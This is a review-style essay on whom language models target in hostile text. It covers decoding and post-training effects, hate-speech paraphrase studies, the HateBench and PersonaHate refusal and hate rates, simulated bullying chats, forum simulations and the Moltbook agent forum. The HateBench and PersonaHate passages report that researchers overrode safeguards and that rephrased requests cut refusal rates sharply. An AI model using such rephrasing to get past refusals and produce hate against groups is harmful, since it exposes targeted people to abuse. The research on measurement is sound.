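Recent models still produce narrow output, but decoding now seems to be the lesser cause. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city in the world. In the 14 models tested, a few acceptable next tokens held most of the probability, and the other acceptable tokens were scattered among unacceptable ones far down the ranking. Raising the temperature mostly shifted probability to unacceptable tokens, because there are so many of them.

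Cutting by rank still discards usable words, however. For each possible next token, the researchers completed the text and had another model judge whether the result made sense. For the first two steps only, they then sampled just from the tokens that passed. The variety of meaning averaged 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best top-k setting and 0.25 for the best nucleus setting, though scores varied a lot from case to case. The researchers also proved that such losses can multiply over a text. If a rule discards half of the good continuations at each of five points, only one in 32 of the good texts remains possible.

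*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measures how much 16 answers to the same prompt differ in meaning, using Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released copies from each stage of training. The Instruct version kept 34% of the base model's variety, and the Think version, which reasons before it answers, kept 38%. Versions that skipped supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and went straight to reinforcement learning, kept 93% on average. The decoding settings were the same throughout, so they can't explain these differences.

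The loss of variety was in meaning more than in vocabulary. On story prompts, the Think version used a wider range of phrases than the base model, but its stories were more alike. A count of different words could therefore miss a narrowing of targets, because a post-trained model might phrase a complaint in many ways but always aim it at the same kind of person.

When a model has fewer plausible next words, a decoding rule also has fewer to remove. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) found that changing the decoding settings typically moved post-trained models' scores on science questions by less than 10%, compared with up to 31% for base models. In the word-association test in *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026), people scored 38.4 for variety, while Mistral, Llama and Qwen scored 14.5, 6.8 and 1.4 at a temperature of 1. Doubling the temperature raised Mistral's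 score to 33.8 and Llama's to 27.5, but Qwen's only to 2.6.

Defaults about demographic groups can be just as persistent. *DAIQ* (2025) examined which demographic attributes models assign to the person asking a question. Representative models kept defaulting to categories such as male and white at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. These attributes describe the questioner, not a target of blame, but temperature hardly affected which group the models assigned.

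*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different models often give very similar answers to open-ended questions, and argued that only changes in training could fix this. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that the study never collected human answers to the same questions. When they asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers used a river, but the rest included many other images. Changing the prompt reliably increased variety, but using min-p sampling, a decoding rule that drops tokens far less probable than the most probable one, did not.

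Decoding is still a plausible explanation for an unusual mix of targets in the output of DialoGPT and the original GPT-3, which had no post-training of this kind. Post-training is the more likely explanation in current assistants.

### Testing whether decoding changes the target

Nucleus and top-k sampling remove improbable words by definition, and the measurements above show that the effect on vocabulary can be large. This may also shift attacks from groups to the person being addressed, but that is an inference, since no study appears to have varied the decoding rule and then counted the targets. The inference is attractive for ToxiChat because both models used the same threshold, so a single cause could explain both shifts.

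A simple first check, which requires no new replies, is to run DialoGPT over each human attack in ToxiChat and see whether the word that identifies the target, such as "you" or "feminists", falls inside the 0.9 nucleus at that point. The cutoff can cause the shift if group names fall outside much more often than "you" does, but not if both nearly always fall inside.

The full experiment would run one model on the same threads under several rules: full sampling, a temperature of 0.7, top-k with a *k* of 40, nucleus sampling at 0.95 and 0.9, and beam search. Ten replies to each of 2,000 threads would make 20,000 per rule. At DialoGPT's rate in ToxiChat, about 1,800 of these would be offensive, enough to estimate a share of them to within two or three percentage points. The estimate would be somewhat less precise if replies to the same thread resemble one another. Beam search gives only one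 reply per thread, so it would need more threads. Labelling could follow the proposed audience experiment, with an extra label for replies that make no sense, which full sampling will produce more often.

If this inference is right, the share of attacks directed at groups should be highest under full sampling and fall as the cutoff excludes more words. The drop should occur mainly in threads where the text given to the model names no group. An equal drop in threads where the text does name a group would suggest that something other than the rarity of group names is responsible, such as milder remarks about the groups that do get mentioned. If the share doesn't change at all, decoding can't be the reason that DialoGPT attacked individuals more than Reddit users did.

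Repeating the experiment with the base and Instruct versions of Olmo 3 would show whether the rule for choosing words still affects whom assistants target. If tighter cutoffs on which words can be sampled change the base model's targets but not the Instruct version's, then post-training had already settled whom the Instruct version targets.

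## What happens to target groups when language models write or rewrite hate speech

A post-trained model can omit the target group even when the text it is rewriting refers to one. In 2024, researchers had three models paraphrase social-media posts, almost all of which referred to an identity group. More than a third of the paraphrases they checked no longer referred to any group.

*Delving into Qualitative Implications of Synthetic Data for Hate Speech Detection* (Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues, 2024) examined whether paraphrases could help train programs that detect hate speech. Its data also provide a strong test of whether models change targets, because each paraphrase has a known human source. The selection problem that complicates the ToxiChat comparison can't explain a difference between a post and its own paraphrase.

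### Paraphrasing the Measuring Hate Speech corpus

The posts came from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus of English posts from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. Annotators had recorded whether each post was hateful and whether it was directed at or about people because of their age, disability, gender, origin, race, religion or sexuality. Casula and colleagues gave a post an identity label if at least half of its annotators had chosen it. This left 35,242 posts, 26% of them hateful. Casula and Tonelli (2024) prepared the corpus the same way in *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* and found only 48 posts with no identity label.

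The three models were Llama-2 Chat 7B, Mistral 7B Instruct and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. The prompt asked them to paraphrase the text and gave no instructions about tone or target. All three used nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9, as in ToxiChat, but this cut-off is less likely to remove a group's name when the name is already in the prompt. The researchers discarded near-copies and badly formatted outputs, which made up 3 to 6% of the total, too few to produce the differences below.

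Two annotators then checked 3,500 texts by hand. They first tried to identify the machine-written texts in a set of 500, of which 125 were human posts, and were right 88% of the time. One sign of machine writing was oddly formal politeness. For example, a model turned "Please stop this queer feminist bullshit" into a request to "kindly halt this conduct", followed by a phrase about "unconventional gender identities and feminist ideologies". The annotators labelled the other 3,000 texts for hatefulness and identity groups. These were all paraphrases, 1,000 from each model, and half were based on hateful posts.

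### What the paraphrases lost

Almost half of the paraphrases had a different hate label from the original, usually because a hateful post had become harmless. Only half of the originals were hateful, so roughly half or more of the hateful posts must have lost that label.

The estimated loss of hate was much higher when measured with a classifier trained on the original posts. When the researchers kept only paraphrases that the classifier labelled the same way as the original, the hateful share fell from 26% to between 2 and 4%. These figures imply that the classifier labelled only about 5% of Llama-2's paraphrases of hateful posts as hateful, and 12% of Mistral's. But it was trained on posts full of slurs and probably missed hate expressed in polite language, so the hand labels are more reliable.

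A few changes went in the opposite direction. One sarcastic post mocked the idea that "brown people" are barbaric for defending their home. Its paraphrase kept the same target but reversed the writer's attitude, seriously calling these people savage for defending their home.

References to gender, race and sexuality fell sharply, while those to religion and disability fell less. More than half of the posts that referred to several identity categories ended up referring to one or none. For example, abuse of Black women could become abuse of women, or abuse that targeted no particular group.

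Refusals account for little of this. Mixtral refused, or described the post instead of rewriting it, in about 50 of its 1,000 outputs (5%), while more than 330 lost their reference to a group. Such failures were more common for Mistral (11%) and Llama-2 (14%), but the researchers found similar changes in targets for all three models.

Changes in vocabulary may explain how a group can disappear from a rewritten post even when the model doesn't refuse the task. For each identity category, the researchers listed the ten words most typical of hateful posts. The lists for the original posts are full of slurs, but the lists for Mixtral's paraphrases contain none and instead include words such as "individuals", "person" and "foolish".

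Casula and colleagues suspect that safety training protects the most common targets of hate best, and that religion and disability lost less because they appear less often in hate-speech datasets. The word lists suggest another explanation. Hateful posts about religion often name the group plainly, and "Muslims" and "Jews" appear on the lists before and after paraphrasing. The original list for gender consists entirely of slurs and swear words, and a model that replaces a gendered slur with "a foolish person" also removes the reference to the group. The original list for disability also contains slurs, but these have clinical equivalents, and Mixtral's list includes "intellectually" and "impaired". Comparing posts that name a group with an ordinary noun to posts that refer to it only through a slur could test this explanation.

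Labelling may account for part of the loss. The corpus's original annotators labelled the posts, while Casula and colleagues' two annotators labelled the paraphrases. The original annotators gave an identity label to all but 48 of 35,000 posts, which suggests that they applied these labels generously. If the other two would have found no target group in some of those posts, the models lost fewer targets than it seems. Having the same two people label the posts as well would settle this.

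The results also don't show how often an attack on a group became an attack on an individual, because the identity labels cover any post about a group, hateful or not. The corpus defines hate speech as targeting people because of characteristics such as race or religion, so a paraphrase that drops the group but keeps the insult may no longer count as hateful. Casula and colleagues' conference slides include an example in which rudeness to an individual survived paraphrasing. "This dude needs a tall glass of STFU" became a remark that he needs "a nice, big dose of 'shut the hell up'". The researchers didn't count such cases, but they released the labelled paraphrases, so another team could count them.

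### Why the group might disappear while the insult remains

Post-training would have this effect if it penalised hate against groups more heavily than ordinary rudeness. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, training favours replies with a high reward but limits how far the model departs from its earlier probabilities. The best solution changes the probability of each reply *y* as follows:

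$$p_{\text{after}}(y) \propto p_{\text{before}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here *r*(*y*) is the reward, and β determines how strongly training keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. In a hypothetical example, 6% of a model's replies attack groups, 4% attack individuals and 90% are harmless. Harmless replies have a reward of 0, attacks on individuals −1 and attacks on groups −3, and β is 1. After training, about 1.6% of replies attack individuals and 0.3% attack groups. Both kinds of attack are rarer, but the share of attacks aimed at groups has fallen from 60% to 17%.

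An early version of ChatGPT wrote generic insults on request but refused to insult identifiable groups. In *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2023) gave the March 2023 version of GPT-4 twenty requests for insults in various literary styles, such as one using alliteration. The model complied, and its insults had an average toxicity score of 0.478 and a maximum of 0.892 on a scale from 0 to 1. Responses to a broad set of ordinary prompts averaged 0.027. The model refused when the researchers added a group, such as a nationality or gender, but they don't say how many such requests they tried. The generic insults had no real victim, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would readily insult the person using it.

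*SORRY-Bench* (2024), which tests when models refuse unsafe requests, reports that most models wouldn't write a racist tweet. This is consistent with a strict rule against attacking groups, but comparing that refusal rate with the rate for personal insults would be a better test.

Developers' safety tools also treat hate as a separate category. OpenAI's moderation tool, which checks text against the company's usage policies, has separate labels for hate and harassment. As of 2025, its definition of hate covered race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status and caste. Meta's safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, has a hate category too. Separate labels let a company treat hate more strictly than harassment, but they aren't evidence that it does.

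The paraphrases fit this explanation only in part. A model can avoid a penalty for insulting groups by leaving out the group, leaving out the insult or refusing altogether. In the "kindly halt" example, the paraphrase kept the group but removed the rudeness. Llama-2 officially has safety safeguards, while Mistral and Mixtral have no official moderation mechanism, yet all three made the posts less hateful, and Llama-2's reduction was only slightly larger. All three had also been trained to follow instructions, which could have taught them a formal style that omits slurs and, with them, the groups they identify. Having versions of one model from before and after each stage of post-training paraphrase the same posts would help separate the effects of style and safety training.

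### When the prompt names a group

If models simply avoided attacks on groups, researchers would struggle to collect many. Two projects collected thousands by naming a group in every prompt.

In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked six models to say something positive, neutral or negative about each of 34 identity groups. Three of the researchers labelled the 11,016 outputs by hand and found 3,641 hateful texts, but 3,301 of these came from models whose safeguards the team had overridden. With their safeguards in place, the models produced hate in 340 of 3,672 cases, or 9%. Half of the prompts asked for something negative, so even if all 340 texts came from those prompts, the models gave hateful answers to less than a fifth of them.

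Across both states combined, the share of hateful outputs ranged from 17% for GPT-4 and OPT to 59% for GPT-3.5. Because more than half of GPT-3.5's outputs were hateful, some must have come from prompts that asked for nothing negative. GPT-4 and OPT probably had similar rates for different reasons. GPT-4 had extensive safety training, while OPT, an older model without instruction training, may often have failed to follow the prompt.

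*PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the same 34 groups and eight models. Each model received 155,380 prompts, half asking for positive views of a group and half for negative ones. Together they wrote 791,283 usable texts. A text counted as hateful if at least four of six automated judges agreed that it was, and 109,788 texts met that threshold. In a check of 400 texts, the majority label from three human annotators matched the automated judges' label 87% of the time.

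| Model | Prompts answered | Hateful share of answers | Hateful texts per 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.2% | 18.7% | 18.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 89.7% | 15.3% | 13.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 78.9% | 15.1% | 11.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 67.1% | 17.5% | 11.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 71.4% | 15.2% | 10.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.5% | 3.6% | 2.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 20.1% | 3.9% | 0.8 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 12.3% | 4.3% | 0.5 |

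The last column is the product of the other two. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1-8B answered about equally often, but GPT-4o-mini produced less than a quarter as much hate. Refusal rates alone would not show this difference, because GPT-4o-mini often answered with something milder, much as the paraphrasing models did.

Refusal rates also depended heavily on how the researchers phrased a request. When they asked directly for negative content about a group, GPT-4o-mini refused 96.2% of the time, and Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude-3-Haiku always refused. With the study's main prompts, GPT-4o-mini refused 29.5% of the time, Gemini-2.5-Flash 79.9% and Claude-3-Haiku 87.7%. Post-training had therefore made these models much less likely to attack a group on request without removing their ability to do so.

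Newer models don't all behave alike. In *HateBench*, GPT-4 produced less than a third as much hate as GPT-3.5 and declined more than twice as often. But Llama-3.1-8B, from 2024, answered almost every prompt in *PersonaHate*. Neither study generated texts with a 2026 model, so their rates may not apply to current assistants.

Both datasets show that models can write hate against groups, but not whether models tend to target individuals instead, because every prompt specified a group. A model that writes a paragraph against immigrants on request might still attack the person it is answering in an open argument.

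### Which groups attract the most hate

The two datasets differ sharply on which groups receive the most hate. The percentages below exclude refusals.

| Group | Hateful in *HateBench* | Hateful in *PersonaHate* |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 61.5% | 4.5% |
| Christians | 61.2% | 5.1% |
| Atheists | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Muslims | 53.0% | 22.8% |
| Jews | 49.0% | 27.0% |
| Women | 46.9% | 19.8% |
| Asian people | 36.3% | 19.4% |
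| Bisexual people | 33.6% | 12.6% |

Men have the highest rate of all 34 groups in *HateBench* and one of the lowest in *PersonaHate*. The *HateBench* figures come from only 200 to 250 texts per group, but a reversal this large can't be due to chance.

The source of the prompts might help explain which groups the generated hate targets. Zhang, Yang and colleagues based many of their prompts on material from 4chan's politics board, so the resulting hate may reflect whom people there despise. Automated judges may also miss some hate against men. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, one of their six judges, on the *HateBench* texts, it scored an F1 of 73.8 (out of 100) for men, compared with 85.5 overall. But it did best on Christians, at 92.8, so its errors can't explain why the rate for Christians is so low in *PersonaHate*.

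Models can refuse more prompts about a group and still produce more hate against it. In *PersonaHate*, the models gave usable answers to 56% of prompts about Jews and 71% of those about men, but 15% of all prompts about Jews led to hateful text, compared with 3% of those about men. Hate was six times as common in usable answers about Jews as in those about men, which far outweighed the additional refusals.

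Other studies find uneven refusals. *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?* (2024) reports high refusal rates for prompts about sexual orientation and the lowest for religion. Several models consistently refused prompts containing the word "gay". Similarly, references to sexuality fell more than references to religion in the paraphrases. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports different refusal patterns for people who belong to two groups than for each group separately. Results for women and for Black people may therefore not predict how a model handles a request about Black women.

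Refusals also vary with the supposed speaker. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026), models refused jokes by men about women more often than jokes by women about men, and seldom refused jokes that people told about their own group. Refusal therefore apparently depends partly on the relationship between speaker and target, not just on which group is insulted. A dialogue model could also infer this relationship from what users write about themselves.

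### Detectors make different errors on human and generated text

The accuracy of automatic hate detectors varies by group, which can skew the results when they are used to count targets in many texts. Shen and colleagues tested Google's Perspective tool on human posts from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus and on their own generated texts.

| Group in the text | F1 on human posts | F1 on generated texts |
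|---|---|---|
| Gay people | 0.804 | 0.667 |
| Lesbians | 0.836 | 0.675 |
| Bisexual people | 0.847 | 0.751 |
| Straight people | 0.757 | 0.834 |

Perspective was more accurate for gay people than for straight people on human posts, but less accurate on generated ones. If most of its errors on generated posts were missed hate speech, researchers who relied on it would undercount hate against gay people in the models' output and conclude that the models had not targeted them.

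Its accuracy also depends on which model wrote the text. F1 was 0.878 for GPT-3.5 and 0.621 for GPT-4, partly because 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts, including compliments, contained swear words, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. Many of the swear words came from the method the researchers used to override the safeguards, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary use. Anyone who compares targets in human and generated text should first check a hand-labelled sample from both sources for each group.

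## Simulated bullying chats and forum threads compared with real ones

The models that paraphrased hateful posts in 2024 worked from text that already had a target. When a model writes a whole conversation, or one user's part in it, the prompt may not specify who attacks whom. Several teams have compared such text with human bullying chats, forum threads and political arguments. None labelled whether each attack was aimed at the addressee, a third party or a group. The bullying study comes closest, because it recorded each speaker's role and the kind of insult. The others mostly measured how toxic the text was.

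Their results therefore give only indirect evidence about targets, such as pronouns or where hostile messages appear in a thread. Some of this evidence points the opposite way from the 2021 Reddit result, in which two models' output attacked individuals more, and most groups less, than people's comments did.

### Bullying chats by teenagers and by models

*Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2026) compares ten group chats by teenagers with 120 by language models. The teenagers were playing roles, so even the human chats don't record actual bullying. Each chat had a victim, bullies and supporters of both sides, and started from one of four situations: a shy boy invites his classmates to watch him dance ballet, a pupil has reported classmates for bringing cigarettes to school, the class has extra homework after parents intervened, or a video of a shy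 pupil dancing awkwardly has spread online.

GPT-4o, Grok-2 and Llama 3.3 each wrote 40 chats about the same situations, with one victim, two bullies and four supporters on each side. The prompt presented the task as research on detecting cyberbullying and allowed swearing and aggression. The teenagers' chats contain 2,192 messages, Llama's 3,300, Grok's 3,960 and GPT-4o's 4,770.

All three models reproduced the basic pattern of bullies dominating victims. The researchers had a GPT model label commands and accusations, which made up 9.05% of human bullies' messages and 4.84% of human victims'. Bullies also had the larger share in every set of generated chats. The gap was wider than in the human teenagers' chats for GPT-4o and Grok, and narrower for Llama.

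The supporters' behaviour changed more. Among the teenagers, the victim's supporters issued the most commands and accusations (19.75% of their messages). In GPT-4o's chats, the bullies' supporters issued the most (19.56%), and in Grok's the two sides were nearly equal. If supporters mostly accuse the other side, accusations in GPT-4o's chats shifted away from the bullies and towards the victim and the victim's friends. This is an inference from the roles, since nobody labelled the target of each accusation.

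The wording of the attacks changed too. The table gives second-person pronouns, such as "you", as a percentage of each role's words.

| | Bullies | Bullies' supporters | Victims | Victims' supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers | 7.51% | 6.43% | 5.69% | 7.20% |
| GPT-4o | 3.61% | 2.73% | 2.54% | 3.65% |
| Grok-2 | 4.93% | 3.69% | 1.53% | 4.54% |
| Llama 3.3 | 5.99% | 3.91% | 3.30% | 3.71% |

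The models used "you" less than humans did in every role. The drop was proportionally largest for Grok's simulated victims, who mostly talked about themselves. First-person pronouns made up 13.02% of their words, compared with 7.58% for human victims, and 76.6% of their messages were apologies or defences, compared with 49.57%.

The kinds of bullying also differed. General insults accounted for 41.91% of the teenagers' bullying, curses and exclusion for 19.70%, defamation for 10.79% and sexist insults for 8.41%. Grok and Llama produced larger shares of sexist insults and of insults about relatives. Grok also wrote some racist insults, which the human chats didn't contain. GPT-4o came closest to the teenagers' mix but had a larger share of general insults. On a measure that is 0 for identical distributions, GPT-4o's mix differed from the teenagers' by 0.032, Grok's by 0.074 and Llama's by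 0.080.

### How this conflicts with the Reddit result

The bullies that Grok and Llama simulated said "you" less than the teenagers did, and more of their insults were sexist. If the two models had the habits that DialoGPT and the original GPT-3 showed on Reddit, their bullies should have said "you" more than the teenagers and relied on plain personal insults. These results also fit poorly with the idea that post-training mainly suppresses insults to groups, which an early ChatGPT refused to write.

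The conflict is only partial. Women were the exception in 2021, so an excess of sexist insults matches that part of the result. GPT-4o fits the older pattern in its reliance on general insults but departs from it in its low use of "you".

A sexist insult also need not target women. A bully who tells the ballet dancer that he moves like a girl is attacking him, though the insult works only if being like a girl is seen as bad. An insult about somebody's mother is usually meant to hurt the person who hears it. The labels record what an insult draws on, not whom it targets.

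### Possible errors in the comparison

Ten chats are a small sample, even if they contain more than 2,000 messages. The reported p-values for the differences in kinds of bullying are all below 10⁻²⁷, but the tests appear to treat every label as independent. Messages in a group chat aren't independent, because friends pick up each other's jokes. One group that liked or avoided sexist jokes could change the human percentage considerably. The homework situation has only two human chats, with 130 messages in total. Recomputing the percentages with each chat left out in turn would show how much they depend on any one chat.

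The mix of situations is a less likely source of error. The ballet story invites sexist insults more than the others do, and it accounts for 49% of the teenagers' messages, 40% of Grok's and 39% of Llama's. On that basis alone, the teenagers should have written the larger share of sexist insults.

A more serious problem is that human experts labelled the kinds of bullying in the teenagers' chats, while GPT-4o labelled them in the generated ones. Kazemi and colleagues report that GPT-4o's labels matched human labels well in a check, but two careful labellers can still classify the same phrase differently. One might label "son of a bitch" a general insult, and the other an insult about a relative. If GPT-4o applied the sexist label too freely, its own chats should show an excess of that label too, but the researchers report none. This counts somewhat against the explanation but doesn't exclude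 it, because GPT-4o may have written fewer sexist remarks. Having GPT-4o label the ten human chats would settle the matter with little work.

The commands, accusations and pronouns don't have this problem, since the researchers used the same method on both kinds of chat.

When a model refused to write a chat, the researchers sent the prompt again until they had enough chats. Their sample therefore shows only what each model writes when it complies, and they don't report how often each one refused. GPT-4o's chats were mild. Three raters, who didn't know which chats were written by humans, found bullying in 16 of 24 excerpts from GPT-4o's chats and in every excerpt from the others. GPT-4o may have complied mainly when it produced a milder story than the one the prompt described.

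GPT-4o's bullies may therefore have said "you" less because they bullied less. That can't explain why Grok's bullies also used a smaller share of second-person words, because Grok's chats were more toxic than the teenagers' and its bullies' profanity rate was more than four times as high.

Even so, pronouns are a weak sign of who the target is. "Loser" can attack the addressee without any pronoun, and in a group chat a bully can humiliate the victim by talking about him to the others, as in "Look, he's crying". The victim's supporters said "you" almost as often as the bullies did, presumably to comfort the victim as well as to attack the bullies. The percentage of pronouns also depends on message length. "You are so pathetic" is 25% second-person pronouns, but a twelve-word message containing the same insult would be only about 8%. If the models wrote longer messages than the teenagers, as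 chat assistants often do, their percentage could be lower even with the same number of personal attacks.

Translation may have added to the gap. The teenagers' chats are an English version of a corpus from 2018, and the originals were probably in Italian. The form of an Italian verb shows its subject, so "sei patetico" means "you're pathetic" without a separate word for "you". A translator has to add the "you", whereas teenagers writing in English often leave it out ("so pathetic"). The models wrote directly in English. To account for the whole gap, translation would need to have added about a fifth of the human bullies' "you"s in the comparison with Llama, which is conceivable, and just over half in the comparison with GPT-4o, which isn't very likely.

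The excess of sexist insults is better evidence than the pronoun figures that the models' attacks differ from real ones, provided the excess remains after relabelling. The pronoun figures could mean either that the attacks focused less on the victim or only that they addressed the victim as "you" less often.

### Hostile opening posts in a simulated forum

Hostility can also change during a conversation. In the teenagers' chats, it was high near the start, peaked again around the middle and then faded. None of the models followed this pattern closely. On a forum, such a change more directly affects who is targeted, because an opening post addresses any reader, while a comment usually answers a particular person.

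In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) simulated the technology forum of Voat, a defunct Reddit-like site with many far-right users. They ran 30 simulations of 30 days each and compared them with 30 real periods of the same length. All the simulated users ran on Dolphin Mistral 24B, a model without the usual safeguards. The researchers chose it because standard assistants tend to be too polite for a contentious forum. Each simulated user had a persona with right-of-centre politics, several interests and one of three toxicity settings. The simulated users had no memory and could see at most three earlier items in a thread.

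A classifier scored every text from 0 to 1 for toxicity.

| Mean toxicity | Real Voat | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Opening posts | 0.031 | 0.116 |
| Comments | 0.189 | 0.161 |
| All texts | 0.119 | 0.143 |

Simulated opening posts were on average almost four times as toxic as real ones, while simulated comments were slightly less toxic than real comments. Opening posts contributed about 11% of the total toxicity (each mean multiplied by the number of texts) on the real forum and 32% in the simulation.

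An opening post can insult its readers in general, but it has no single addressee to attack, so its hostility is more likely to be directed at a politician, a company or a group. The simulation may therefore have had relatively fewer attacks on the person being answered, which would again be the reverse of 2021. But comments can also attack people outside the conversation, and the researchers didn't label targets in either layer.

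The result is harder to interpret because the classifier's developers trained it on ToxiGen, a large set of machine-written statements for detecting implicit hate speech. It probably recognises contempt for a group more reliably than personal insults such as "you clearly can't read", so the table may mostly describe hostility towards groups and miss many personal attacks in the comments. Because its training text was machine-written, the classifier may also treat generated posts differently from human ones.

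Part of the difference may also come from what the simulated users were posting. The settings made them 12 times as likely to get the option to share a link as the option to write an ordinary post. When a simulated user shared a link, it read the article and wrote a commentary, which became the opening post. A person might share the same article with only its headline and save the angry remark for the comments. In that case, the simulation would have moved the opinion from the comments to the opening post without changing its target. Comparing only opening posts that contain the writer's own opinion would remove this problem.

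The personas probably contributed as well. In a separate set of ten-day runs, replacing them with neutral ones cut mean toxicity by 46.7% overall but by only 26.2% in comments. The number of posts and comments hardly changed, so toxicity must have fallen more steeply in opening posts. Removing only the political leanings made little difference, as did changing the temperature from 0.6 to 0.3 or 0.9. For this model, the personas therefore affected toxicity far more than temperature did. However, the short runs were about three times as toxic as the main ones, so the percentages may not apply to the main runs.

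Tomašević and colleagues released the simulation's output, so another team could take the most toxic opening posts and comments, add an equal number from the real forum, and label the target of each. This would show whether hostility towards addressees fell or the classifier missed it.

### Hostile comments on a forum for AI agents

Moltbook, a Reddit-like site that opened in January 2026, seems at first to show the opposite pattern. Only AI agents can post there. Each acts for a person and, during the period studied, returned regularly to carry out a list of instructions. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days, then used a classifier to sort about 2.5 million of them by topic and level of harm. The classifier labelled 3.1% of these "toxic", a category for harassment, insults, hate speech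 and demeaning language.

Only 29.8% of comments labeled toxic appeared under posts labeled toxic, whereas 61.0% of safe comments appeared under safe posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues infer that commenters brought much of the toxic material into harmless threads. Most of these comments were probably replies to the post's author. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) found in *Agents in the Wild* that 88.8% of comments in Moltbook's first nine days answered the post directly and almost none were more than one reply deeper.

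But 29.8% is high for such a rare label. If about 3% of posts were toxic and toxic comments fell on posts at random, only about 3% of those comments would be under toxic posts. The actual share is about ten times that, so hostile posts do seem to attract hostile comments. The other 70.2% weren't all under harmless posts, because the classifier had two more harmful labels, "manipulative" and "malicious", which together cover about a quarter of the material. If the remaining posts had the same mix of labels as the site as a whole, roughly half of all toxic comments were under posts labelled safe or merely edgy. That is still a large share, and it differs from the Voat simulation, but it doesn't make the post irrelevant.

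It is also unclear how much of this comes from the language models themselves. Ten accounts produced 20.5% of everything labelled toxic, manipulative or malicious. The most prolific posted near-copies of the same text, which may not have been aimed at anyone in particular. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found signs of coordination, such as shared naming patterns or duplicate posts, in 13.7% of agents. Activity rose and fell with North American and European business hours, so people were probably directing many of the agents. Owners may have told their agents to insult strangers, but the researchers could not see the instructions.

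The labels give little information about who was targeted. "Toxic" covers both an insult to one agent and hatred of a group, and *When Agents Talk* (2026), another study of the site, puts harassment and identity-based hostility into one class. Zerhoudi and colleagues classify rhetoric against humans, the most obvious target group on a forum of AI agents, as "manipulative". Zhang, Mei and colleagues used keywords to count it separately and found it in 0.47% of posts, compared with 9.92% that were favourable to humans. Keywords can't reliably distinguish an attack from a joke or a quotation, but open hostility towards humans was apparently rare.

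Moltbook doesn't seem to be especially toxic overall. Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026), in *AI-human hybrid conversations*, had AI agents continue real Reddit discussions about entertainment, gaming, technology and relationships. The agents' comments were much less toxic than the human ones, even when the agents had personas based on Reddit users. Moltbook's comments were less toxic still, but its threads were about other subjects, so that comparison is less close. In the Voat simulation, by contrast, the generated text was more toxic than the human text, probably in large part because the simulation used an uncensored model.

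The agents' comments on the Reddit discussions also resembled one another more than people's did. The average similarity between two comments was 0.541 for agents without personas, 0.458 for agents with personas and 0.225 for people. A narrower range of ideas might mean a narrower range of targets, but Chakraborty and colleagues didn't examine whom the comments criticised.

### Telling imitated users from real ones

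A simulated forum differs from a real one in many ways at once, so it is easier to see what a model changes when it writes a single reply as a real user, to a message that user actually answered. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine openly available models write such replies as users of X, Bluesky and Reddit's r/politics. The researchers took 20 replies from each user, for a total of 5,000 from X, 9,840 from Reddit and a smaller number from Bluesky. The models had to answer in one sentence.

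The researchers then trained a classifier to tell the generated replies from human ones. Guessing would be right half the time. When the prompt described the user's interests and style, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model on every platform. After the researchers tried several improvements, including picking the most human-looking of 20 candidate replies, it was still right about 70 to 80% of the time.

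A second classifier used measurable features such as word count, emojis and a toxicity score. Toxicity was among the most helpful features for nearly all the models. On X and Reddit, it became more important after the improvements, which had removed some of the easier clues.

This doesn't show whether the models were more or less toxic than people. The importance of a feature shows how much it helps to separate two sets of text, not which set has more of it. The toxicity score would be just as useful if 10% of human replies and 2% of generated ones were toxic as it would be with the percentages swapped. The classifier also doesn't take into account whom a reply attacks. A model could choose the same targets as people and still be detected because it used longer words, which became the strongest clue after the improvements.

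Base versions of Llama, Mistral and Apertus were harder to detect than the instruction-tuned versions, and a much larger Llama was no harder to detect than a small one. So training a model to be an assistant seems to make its replies less like what people write online, and making the model larger doesn't seem to reverse this. Post-training is therefore a plausible cause of differences in hostility too, but the assistants' tidier style alone may explain why they were easier to detect.

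Fine-tuning on the platforms' own replies didn't close the gap. It made some instruction-tuned models harder to detect but made several models, especially base ones, easier to detect. Giving a model ten examples of the user's own replies reduced the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6%, and adding relevant earlier posts by the same user reduced it by a further 2 to 10%. Sheng and colleagues seemingly got better results from further training, which lowered DialoGPT's rate of personal attacks about working from home to the human level. The two results are compatible, because a model can match the rate of attacks in its training data and still write sentences unlike those of people on the platform.

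The changes that made replies harder to detect also made them less similar in meaning to what the user had actually said. Median similarity fell from 0.34 to 0.28 on Bluesky, and it also fell on X and Reddit. A reply that sounds more like a real user is therefore not necessarily closer to that user's opinions, and there is no reason to assume it is closer in its choice of target.

### When imitation turns into exaggeration

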